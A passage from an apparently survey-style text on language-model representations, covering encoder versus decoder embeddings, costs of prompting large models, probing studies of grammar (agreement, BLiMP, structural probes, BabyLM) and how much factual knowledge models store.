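| English, 0.5B parameters | 53.66 | 52.12 | 56.54 |
| English, 1B | 54.77 | 52.93 | 57.56 |
| Japanese, 0.5B | 62.07 | 57.13 | 62.81 |
| Japanese, 1B | 63.51 | 61.50 | 66.36 |
| Japanese retrieval only, 0.5B | 61.11 | 50.17 | 55.47 |
| Japanese retrieval only, 1B | 60.52 | 56.38 | 65.03 |

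When the encoder and decoder had equal pretraining, the encoder scored higher on every average. When the decoder had hundreds of times as much pretraining, it scored higher on every average except Japanese retrieval at half a billion parameters, where the encoder still led by more than five points. At one billion parameters, the encoder no longer led on Japanese retrieval.

Other things matter besides the amount of pretraining text. Okada and colleagues also adapted two English decoders of about half a billion parameters, one pretrained on roughly 100 billion tokens and the other on 18 trillion. Their average scores are about 57.7 and 57.2, so the model pretrained on 180 times less text did slightly better. The quality or type of the text may explain this.

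The evidence doesn't yet include an encoder pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. Okada and colleagues' English encoder led by 2.1 points a quarter of the way through its main pretraining stage and by 1.5 at the end of pretraining, so its lead might have kept shrinking with more training. But Ettin's encoders were still ahead after far longer training. Okada and colleagues also left out LLM2Vec's masked-word step to keep the training budgets equal, which may have lowered the decoders' scores. On present evidence, encoders make better use of a fixed training budget, and decoders do better in practice because companies have already paid to pretrain them.

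### Cost compared with prompting a large language model

A language model can also do most embedding tasks directly from a prompt. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared ten large language models with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks from MTEB. Costs are for one pass through all the tasks, at March and June 2026 prices.

| Model | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | Average | Cost |
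|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 77.6 | $154 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 84.8 | 53.6 | 62.4 | 73.9 | $103 |
| Octen-8B, embeddings | 90.1 | 65.1 | 56.0 | 77.2 | $0.11 |
| Jina-v5-Nano, embeddings | 89.6 | 60.4 | 47.4 | 73.9 | $0.01 |

The best language model and the best embedding model were statistically tied, although their costs differed by a factor of about 1,400. Jina-v5-Nano, with only 212 million parameters, matched the average score of a language model with 27 billion. The text that reasoning models generate while working towards an answer accounted for between 28% and 81% of their cost.

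The classification tests favoured the embedding models, which could compare a text with labelled examples, while the language models had only a description of the task. The retrieval tests favoured the language models, which could read the entire collection in the prompt because no collection had more than 415 documents.

For larger collections, embeddings can find a shortlist of documents, which a language model then reorders. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where matching a question to the right document takes reasoning, reordering raised the score from 22.3 to 35.1. It didn't help on ordinary search datasets, where embeddings alone scored 63.1 and the best reordered results scored 60.3. Reordering cost $10 to $30 per benchmark.

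When a task has enough labeled examples, a small fine-tuned encoder can perform at least as well as a prompted model and be cheaper. El Assadi and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Gonzalez in which fine-tuned encoders about the size of BERT matched or beat large language models, including GPT-4o, at text classification for a tenth to a hundredth of the cost.

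## What models learn about grammar from raw text

High scores on classification or search reveal little about grammar, because models can often find the answer from the choice of words. Failing HANS doesn't prove that a model lacks grammatical knowledge either, since BERT seemed to contain grammatical information that it did not use. Researchers have therefore tested for this knowledge more directly, by comparing the probabilities that a language model gives to a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and by training probes to recover grammatical information from a model's frozen vectors.

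### Agreement with a distant subject

An English verb agrees with its subject, which may not be the nearest noun. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", *cabinet* is singular and sits closer to the verb than *keys*. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, call such a noun an attractor. A language model passes their test if

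P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet)

"Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies" (Linzen et al., 2016) tests whether a network can predict if a verb should be singular or plural, using about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia. Most of the examples are easy, since a network given only the common nouns before the verb, in order, chose the wrong form just 4.2% of the time. Accuracy on sentences with attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number, is therefore much more informative than overall accuracy.

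An LSTM trained on labels for singular and plural verbs had an error rate of 0.83% overall and 17.6% on sentences with four attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number. An LSTM of the same size, trained only to predict the next word, had an error rate of 6.78% overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Even a Google language model with a billion parameters was wrong 28.5% of the time on sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that language modelling alone was not enough to learn agreement.

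Later work overturned this conclusion. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, trained larger LSTMs as language models on Wikipedia text in four languages. They also changed the test so that models couldn't rely on meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model can choose the right verb form because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. The researchers therefore replaced the content words with random ones of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the model still has to choose *finds* over *find*.

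| Language | 5-gram counts, nonsense | LSTM, original sentences | LSTM, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 52.8 | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| English | 43.4 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Hebrew | 61.7 | 94.7 | 80.8 |
| Russian | 56.8 | 96.1 | 88.8 |

The LSTMs lost between 7 and 14 points on nonsense sentences, so meaning helped them but did not account for most of their success. The English figures are the least reliable because they come from 41 original sentences, some of which allow both verb forms. In all four languages, LSTMs with lower perplexity tended to be better at agreement.

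Gulordava and colleagues also beat the earlier language models on Linzen's test, which they credit to a careful choice of architecture and training settings. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) found that LSTMs succeed if they have enough capacity. Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, since Google's model was very large for its time, although it was trained on news and the test came from Wikipedia.

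### BLiMP and a wider range of grammar

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests other parts of grammar as well as agreement. It covers 67 kinds of contrast, with 1,000 minimal pairs generated from templates for each. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small respect, which makes one of them unacceptable. The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows six of the twelve categories. The human scores are for individual people, whose majority vote matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time.

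| Category | Acceptable / unacceptable | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | *Many girls insulted themselves / herself* | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject and verb | *These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla* | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Objects that verbs allow | *Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark* | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Words like *ever* | *The truck has clearly / ever tipped over* | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
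| Quantifiers | *No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys* | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Limits on questions | *Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes?* | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All twelve | | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

GPT-2 came close to human accuracy on subject-verb agreement but was well behind on contrasts that depend on meaning or on where in a sentence a question word can be moved from. Even on agreement, its accuracy fell by 22 points when a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb, as in *The sisters of Cheryl bake*.

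The amount of training text seems to matter more than the type or size of the network. The LSTM and a transformer trained on a similar amount of Wikipedia text both scored about 70%, while GPT-2, trained on about a hundred times as much text, scored higher. Four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, scored nearly the same overall.

A high score on one contrast doesn't prove that a model has learned the general rule. The clause after *Brett knew what* needs a gap where the object would normally be, while the clause after *Brett knew that* must not have one. The models mostly detected a missing gap after *what* but failed to detect an unwanted gap after *that*, although a single rule covers both.

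BLiMP's templates also produce odd sentences, such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*. Warstadt and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the sentences also have little structural variety. A thousand pairs from one template are therefore weaker evidence than a thousand pairs with varied structures.

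### Probing seventeen kinds of linguistic information

Minimal pairs test a model's predictions but don't show what its vectors contain. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) froze ELMo, GPT and BERT and trained linear probes to perform seventeen tasks using the models' vectors. The table compares some of the results with those of specialised systems that did not use pretrained contextual vectors. A supertag is a detailed label for a word's grammatical role.

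| Task | GloVe | ELMo | BERT-large | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 90.5 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 98.0 |
| Supertags | 71.6 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 94.7 |
| Role of a preposition | 40.8 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 66.9 |
| Named entities | 53.2 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 91.4 |
| Finding grammatical errors | 14.9 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 39.8 |

A linear probe often came close to a specialised system or beat it. It did badly at named entities and at some tasks that require precise grammatical detail, such as identifying the phrases that *and* joins. The vectors might lack this information, or a linear probe might be too simple to extract it.

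Liu and colleagues tried stronger probes on ELMo to test whether its word vectors lacked grammatical information or held it in a form that a linear probe could not read. In detecting grammatical errors, a linear probe scored 29.4, a probe with a hidden layer scored 47.5, and an LSTM probe with about as many parameters as the hidden-layer probe scored 48.9. Most of the information was therefore present in each word's vector, but the linear probe could not read it. In naming the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree, the same three probes scored 67.5, 78.8 and 85.0. The LSTM's extra gain suggests that a single word's vector lacked some of the information this task needs, though an LSTM can also gather information that is spread over the vectors of neighbouring words.

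Liu and colleagues also compared source tasks by training ELMo's architecture on the same small collection of parsed newspaper text, once as a language model and once for each of eleven supervised tasks. They probed all twelve networks on nine target tasks. With a learned mixture of layers, the language model averaged 66.5, and the networks trained on the two best supervised tasks, supertagging and labelling grammatical relations, averaged 66.1 each. For an individual target task, a closely related source task usually worked better than language modelling.

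When every task used the same text, language modelling beat the others by less than half a point. Its best single layer was the character-based input layer, which has no information about context. Its practical advantage came from scale. ELMo's original language model, trained on about 800 million tokens, averaged 79.1 with its best layer.

### Information across layers

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the first layer of LSTMs such as ELMo's did best on most probing tasks, while the best layer in transformers varied and was usually near the middle. In ELMo-style models, the layers best at predicting neighbouring words tended to do worse on the probing tasks.

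In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained probes on mixtures of BERT's layers to measure which layers contributed most to each linguistic task. Information about parts of speech appeared first, followed by parse structure, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Traditional NLP systems performed these steps in the same order. The order could vary for individual sentences, and an early analysis of an ambiguous word could change once information from higher layers clarified the word's meaning.

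The layers' resemblance to a pipeline may be partly a by-product of word prediction. Liu and colleagues suggest that the higher layers contain some information about meaning because it happens to help with the pretraining task, rather than because those layers specialise in meaning.

### Parse trees as distances between vectors

Most probes predict one label at a time, which leaves open whether the vectors represent the structure of the whole sentence. Take "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from the Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*. A simplified parse tree links each word to the word it depends on:

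```
was
├── chef
│   ├── The
│   └── ran
│       ├── who
│       └── to
│           └── store
│               └── the
└── out
    └── of
        └── food
```

In the sentence, *store* is next to *was* and *chef* is six words away. In the tree, *chef* is one link from *was* and *store* is four. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between word vectors match these tree distances. A network's vectors also hold much besides grammar, so the probe first learns a matrix B that picks out the relevant part. The squared distance between words i and j is then

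d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training on parsed sentences adjusts B so that, for every pair of words in a sentence, this number is as close as possible to the number of links between them. The same B is used for all sentences.

Squared distances can represent a tree exactly if each link has its own perpendicular direction. Suppose B puts *chef* at (0, 0, 0, 0), *ran* at (1, 0, 0, 0), *to* at (1, 1, 0, 0), *store* at (1, 1, 1, 0) and *was* at (0, 0, 0, 1). The squared distance from *was* to *chef* is 1, and from *was* to *store* is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Hewitt and Manning recover a tree from a network's vectors by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance, and then count how many links are correct.

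| Vectors | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no vectors | 48.9% |
| ELMo's input layer, no context | 26.8% |
| The same with a random LSTM on top | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The random LSTM is the most useful baseline because its vectors have as many dimensions as ELMo's and also depend on context. Pretraining raised ELMo's score 17 points above this baseline, and BERT-large scored 23 points above it. The projection B needed only 64 to 128 dimensions, and adding more did not improve the results. The resulting trees are less accurate than a parser's, and some contain links that no parser would make, such as one between *the* and a verb.

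### Whether a probe finds grammar or learns it

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the pretrained model has learned. With enough parameters and labels, it could memorise that *cat* is a noun. Random baselines like Hewitt and Manning's partly address this objection, because a probe that relies only on its own training should do equally well on vectors from an untrained network.

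Hewitt and Liang proposed a more direct check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that *cat* might always have label 12 and *ran* label 3. These labels have nothing to do with language, and a probe can only memorise them. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

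When trained on ELMo's representations, a probe with a hidden layer tagged parts of speech about as accurately as a linear probe but was much better at memorising random labels. The linear probe's accuracy is therefore better evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random labels, than by accuracy alone. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at tagging parts of speech, but probes on its second layer were considerably more selective.

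Another reply, from Voita and Titov (2020), measures how hard the probe has to work. Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the vectors. The sender transmits the first batch of labels without any help, trains a probe on them, uses its predictions to encode the next batch more briefly, and repeats this with ever more data. If there are K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first batch, the total length in bits is

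L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ P(labels of batch i + 1 | their vectors, probe trained on batches 1 to i)

Encoding 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If a probe trained on one set of vectors gives the right label a probability of 0.9 after 100 examples, the remaining labels take 0.152 bits each, and the total is about 237 bits. If a probe trained on a second set needs 500 examples to reach that probability, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the shorter code shows that the first set of vectors makes the property easier to learn.

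Neither method shows that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the vectors and see how the model's predictions change. OpenAI's team had done this on a small scale with the sentiment unit. Elazar and colleagues' *amnesic probing* (2020) removes a property from BERT's vectors until a linear probe can no longer find it, then measures how much worse BERT becomes at predicting hidden words. How easily a probe could find a property was a poor predictor of how much removing it hurt BERT's performance. Probing scores are therefore evidence of what a classifier can extract, but finding out what a model relies on requires interventions or tests of its behaviour.

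BERT's failures on HANS fit this distinction, since its vectors contain most of the parse tree.

### How much text grammar takes

RoBERTa learned from about 30 billion words, far more than any child hears. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared it with versions trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. The comparison used classifier probes, description length, BLiMP and fine-tuning on five SuperGLUE tasks.

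| What they tested | Where most of the improvement came |
|---|---|
| Syntax, by probing | 90% of it by about 10 million words |
| Meaning, such as semantic roles, by probing | Mostly by 100 million, with a slight rise after that |
| Agreement, in BLiMP | Between 1 million and 10 million |
| Question words and their gaps, in BLiMP | 90% of it between 1 million and 100 million |
| Pronouns that require common sense, by probing | Between 1 billion and 30 billion |
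| SuperGLUE | Fastest above 1 billion, mostly still rising at 30 billion |

When trained on 100 million words, RoBERTa scored within nine points of people on BLiMP, and training on 300 times as much text added only six more points. Models probably learn agreement early because it is very common and often involves neighbouring words. Contrasts between quantifiers remained difficult even after training on 30 billion words.

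These results also show that extrapolating from one kind of model is risky. Warstadt and colleagues had estimated from their LSTM and a small transformer that learning the hardest parts of BLiMP at a human level would take well over 10²⁰ tokens, but RoBERTa made most of its progress on several of those parts within 100 million words.

Measuring description length gave nearly the same results as ordinary probing. Zhang and colleagues had expected more pretraining to make grammatical information easier to extract even after accuracy levelled off, but they found no clear sign of this. They caution that their measure mostly reflected the probe's final accuracy, so it may have missed such a change.

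The late rise on SuperGLUE is harder to explain. Learning common-sense knowledge probably takes more text than learning grammar. The models may also learn to represent grammar long before they learn to rely on it. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which RoBERTa learned to represent grammatical features but needed orders of magnitude more text to favour them over superficial ones.

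In T5's experiments, however, a model trained on half a billion distinct tokens, repeated 64 times, did as well on SuperGLUE as one trained on 34 billion. Zhang and colleagues note that T5 always trained for the same number of updates, whereas the smaller RoBERTa models stopped early. Some of the apparent need for billions of words may therefore be a need for longer training.

### BabyLM and a child's amount of text

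These amounts matter to linguists because Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears fit many possible grammars, so children must be born with constraints that lead them to the right one. If a network without such constraints learned human-level grammar from similar input, that would show that the constraints are not strictly necessary. Estimates of a child's input range from about 10 million to 100 million words.

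The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train the best model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 100-million-word corpus with 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million of children's stories and 20 million of film subtitles. The rest is mostly simple Wikipedia articles and adult dialogue. In 2025 the organisers also limited training to the equivalent of ten passes through the data, because the 2024 entries had improved with more passes and no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times.

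Changes to the training task or the architecture have helped most. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to restore hidden ones. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 winner among models trained on 10 million words, which adjusted which words it hid during training, hiding easy ones less often. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by putting simple sentences first, but orderings chosen by hand did not help consistently. In a new track, models could learn from a larger model's feedback on the text they wrote, but they generally scored lower than models trained on 100 million words of text alone.

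The systems compared so far have not matched people's grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon conclude in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) that models trained on child-like text generally score below people on tests of syntax. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 BabyLM challenge. By September, the best English BLiMP score posted in that track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). That is about eight points below the average person in Warstadt and colleagues' study. It is about the same as RoBERTa's 2020 score with 100 million words, though RoBERTa was trained on different text and without a cap on repetition.

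Text that resembles the language children encounter is not clearly better for learning grammar than other text. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites a small masked language model, trained on 30 million words of speech to children, that matched the syntax scores of much larger models trained on a thousand times as much text. But Bazin and colleagues find mixed effects across studies. Speech to children made up only about a tenth of the training text for the 2024 winner of the BabyLM Challenge, and the 2025 winner among models trained on 10 million words used none.

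These models also differ from children in ways that make either outcome hard to interpret. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words trains on a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. But a child also sees what people are talking about and can follow their gestures, so a text-only model's failure would not show that grammar has to be innate. Bazin and colleagues add that minimal pairs give models an easier task than people can handle, since a person can judge a single sentence without seeing an ungrammatical version beside it.

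## What models learn about facts from raw text

Static word vectors already captured some facts. In word2vec's analogies, *Paris* − *France* + *Italy* gave *Rome*. But this method needs an example pair to indicate the relation, and it can only return the word with the closest vector. BERT can fill in the blank in "Dante was born in ___", where the sentence names the person and states the relation. If such completions are usually right, pretraining has turned raw text into something like a knowledge base, a database of facts that programs can look up.

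### LAMA

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested this idea with a benchmark called LAMA (Language Model Analysis). It starts from facts stored as triples, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). The team wrote one template for each relation, filled in the subject, and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the missing object, without fine-tuning. A model scored only if it ranked the right word first. Every answer is a single token, which excludes many names.

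Most of the facts in LAMA (34,039) come from the database Wikidata and cover 41 relations. LAMA also includes 5,527 dates and places of birth and death, 11,458 common-sense facts from the collection ConceptNet (*ravens can fly*), and 305 SQuAD questions rewritten as statements.

One baseline always gives the most common answer for the relation. Another is a relation extraction system trained on labelled sentences to extract triples. Petroni and colleagues gave this system sentences that state the tested facts and generous help with matching names. The table shows the percentage of first answers that were correct.

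| Facts | Most common answer | Relation extraction | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 4.6 | 13.8 | 5.5 | 16.1 |
| Date of birth | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Wikidata, one-to-one | 1.8 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 74.5 |
| Wikidata, many-to-one | 23.9 | 33.8 | 3.6 | 34.2 |
| Wikidata, many-to-many | 22.0 | 36.7 | 5.7 | 24.3 |
| Wikidata, all 41 relations | 22.0 | 33.8 | 4.7 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 4.8 | – | 6.1 | 19.2 |

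BERT-large did about as well on Wikidata facts as the extraction system, even without a sentence to read. Its most impressive result, 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as a country and its capital, covers only two relations and 937 facts. On many-to-many relations, such as which countries have diplomatic ties, it was barely better than always giving the most common answer.

BERT-large's wrong answers were usually of the right type. For example, it ranked Rome just ahead of the correct answer, Florence, as the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned only which names tend to occur together, a possibility that later work examined.

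### Guesses from names, prompts and associations

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) noticed that BERT often seemed to guess from the sound of a name. It correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. They removed LAMA questions whose subject contains the answer, such as who makes the Apple Watch, and questions where BERT associates part of a person's name with the right language, city or country. Once these were removed, BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% to 23.0%.

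A model can also guess an answer from the template. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second test from the same 41 relations, in which every possible answer to a relation is correct equally often. BERT-large scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on the new test. Its five most frequent predictions for each relation made up 52% of its answers on average, though the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the questions. When the team hid the subject as well, so that BERT saw only "___ was born in ___", its predictions were still strongly correlated with those for named people.

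This also explains why some odd templates work well. On LAMA's questions about where a person worked, the template "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second template describes a different relation, but it makes BERT favour cities that are common answers in the dataset.

*Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (Dufter, Kassner and Schütze, 2021) tested static fastText vectors on factual questions. For each question, the method took the subject's vector and chose the nearest word from a list of the relation's possible answers. It had no other information about the relation, so when asked which country Paris is the capital of, it chose the country most similar to *Paris*. It scored 41.2%, while BERT-base, choosing from the same list, scored 39.6%. The static vectors needed a vocabulary of a million tokens to reach that score, and with BERT's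 30,000 tokens they scored 26.9%. They also needed the list, whereas BERT can usually infer that the answer should be a country. When the type of answer is given, however, BERT seems to have little advantage over choosing the most similar word.

### Negation and misleading words

A model that relies on association should have trouble with the word *not*, which reverses a statement's meaning without changing its topic. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted a negation into LAMA's statements. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with *fly*. On many-to-one relations, it gave the same first answer with and without the negation 45% of the time, and an ELMo model trained on Wikipedia and news did so 89% of the time.

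Kassner and Schütze also put a misleading word in front of questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. After "Talk? Birds can", it predicted *talk*. When the added word was a wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly, its accuracy on many-to-one relations fell from 100% to 40%. When the word was a random answer from another relation, accuracy fell only to 78%.

Negated sentences are rare in ordinary text, which may be why BERT handled them badly. To test whether more of them would help, Kassner and Schütze trained BERT from scratch on invented sentences, half of them negated. It memorised about 90% of them, but got only 20% right when it had to make inferences, such as that someone *good* is *not bad*. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. BERT could therefore learn negation from labels, though it had not learned it by predicting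 hidden words.

These tests support part of Petroni and colleagues' claim. On Cao and colleagues' balanced questions, BERT-large scored 16.5%, while always giving the most common answer would score about 1.7%. Names may still have helped with some questions, but pretraining had taught BERT many associations between particular people, places and things. BERT was nevertheless a poor substitute for a knowledge base, because about half of its LAMA score depended on which answers were common in the test, and it often gave the same answer to a statement and its negation.

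### Answering questions without documents

T5 can give answers of several words to ordinary questions, which allows a more practical test than filling in one hidden token. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) fine-tuned it on questions and answers without giving it any documents. They called this closed-book question answering because the model has to rely on what its weights contain. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched a reference answer. The first two columns use questions that people typed into a search engine, and the TriviaQA column uses questions from quiz websites.

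| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| T5, 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| T5, 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| T5, 11 billion, extra pretraining | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| Best system that searches documents | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |

T5's scores rose with model size on all three datasets. Extra pretraining hid only names and dates in Wikipedia sentences, so T5 spent more of its training on facts and less on predictable words. This added 8.7 points on TriviaQA, more than growing from 3 to 11 billion parameters did.

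The scoring method was too strict. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's answers to Natural Questions that it had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were wrong. Some of the rest were worded differently from the dataset's answer, such as by giving an actress's full name, or were correct but missing from the dataset. Counting these as correct and removing unanswerable questions would raise T5's accuracy to 57.8%.

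But fine-tuning may have supplied some of the answers. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) found that about 30% of the test questions in these datasets repeat training questions. A closed-book model other than T5 could not produce any answer that was missing from its fine-tuning data. GPT-3's 71.2% on trivia questions is better evidence that models learn facts in pretraining, because GPT-3 was not fine-tuned on them.

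### How often a fact appears

Quiz questions tend to concern well-known facts, so Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested how much a model's accuracy depends on how often a fact appears in its training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, they counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about ten such documents and over 55% of those that had about ten thousand. The counts are approximate, since only a third of the documents in a sample contained enough information to answer the question.

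People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a selection of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those that had had few. The number of relevant documents therefore affects what a model learns.

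Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. By extending the trend for BLOOM, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. This estimate is very uncertain because such a model would be millions of times larger than any they tested. Adding more web text would not help much either, because different web collections mostly cover the same facts. Giving the model a few paragraphs from a search of Wikipedia helped with both common and rare facts, and most with rare ones.

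### Why a fact needs several wordings

A fact that appears in many documents also appears in many wordings, so counting documents cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of varied wording. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated them by using invented facts. They generated 100,000 people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and a work city determined by the employer, and stated these facts in a six-sentence biography of each person. They pretrained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and then tested it on questions about the other half.

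With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. Larger models and longer training did not help. The next table shows the effect of varying the pretraining text. Its last column gives how often a simple probe could identify the employer from the model's vectors before the biography had stated any of the six attributes.

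| Biographies of each person | Questions answered | Employer found by probe |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.7% | about 2% |
| Five, reworded, in the same order | 41% | 5.5% |
| Five, same sentences in different orders | 70% | 97.0% |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The probe suggests why. If the employer always comes fifth, pretraining only ever practises the prediction

P(employer | name, birth date, birth city, university, subject)

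When the attributes always appear in the same order, the model can predict the employer from the whole preceding text without linking it to the name. A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains only the name, so the model lacks the context its prediction depends on. When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes directly after the name, and the model has to learn P(employer | name) as well. The birth date always came first in the single biographies, and it was the only attribute the model could often recall from them, with 33% accuracy.

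Fine-tuning on questions after pretraining did not fix this, but including questions about half of the people in pretraining raised accuracy on the rest to 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore recommend rewriting important but rare documents in several ways before pretraining. The people are invented and the training text is almost entirely about them, so the percentages do not carry over to web text, but the experiments do show that a model can memorise a sentence without being able to use the fact in it.

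### How many facts fit in a model

The same method can measure how much a model stores, because the information in an invented fact is known exactly. Choosing one of D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits. For one of these people, that gives:

- birth date, 67,200 possibilities: 16.0 bits
- birth city, 200: 7.6 bits
- university, 300: 8.2 bits
- subject of study, 100: 6.6 bits
- employer, 263: 8.0 bits

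The work city adds nothing, since it follows from the employer. The total is about 47 bits per person, leaving out the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million people. After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, whatever their depth or width. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this gives

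7 billion × 2 = 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes

That would hold the attributes of about 300 million such people. Allen-Zhu and Li believe it is also more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, although the comparison relies on a rough estimate of their content.

Real models are unlikely to reach this limit, because it requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. It fell by a further factor of 20 when seven eighths of the training text was useless. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced that loss to a factor of two. Rare facts are therefore harder to learn from web text, both because they seldom appear and because much of the surrounding text is irrelevant.

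Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorising the strings. For a dataset x and a trained model θ, the amount memorised is

bits needed to write down x − bits needed to write down x with the help of θ

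With 1,024 equally likely tokens, encoding each one takes 10 bits. If the trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, encoding that token takes only 1 bit, and the model has stored the other 9. As the dataset grows, the total number of stored bits rises until the model reaches its capacity. By this measure, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 25 billion bits.

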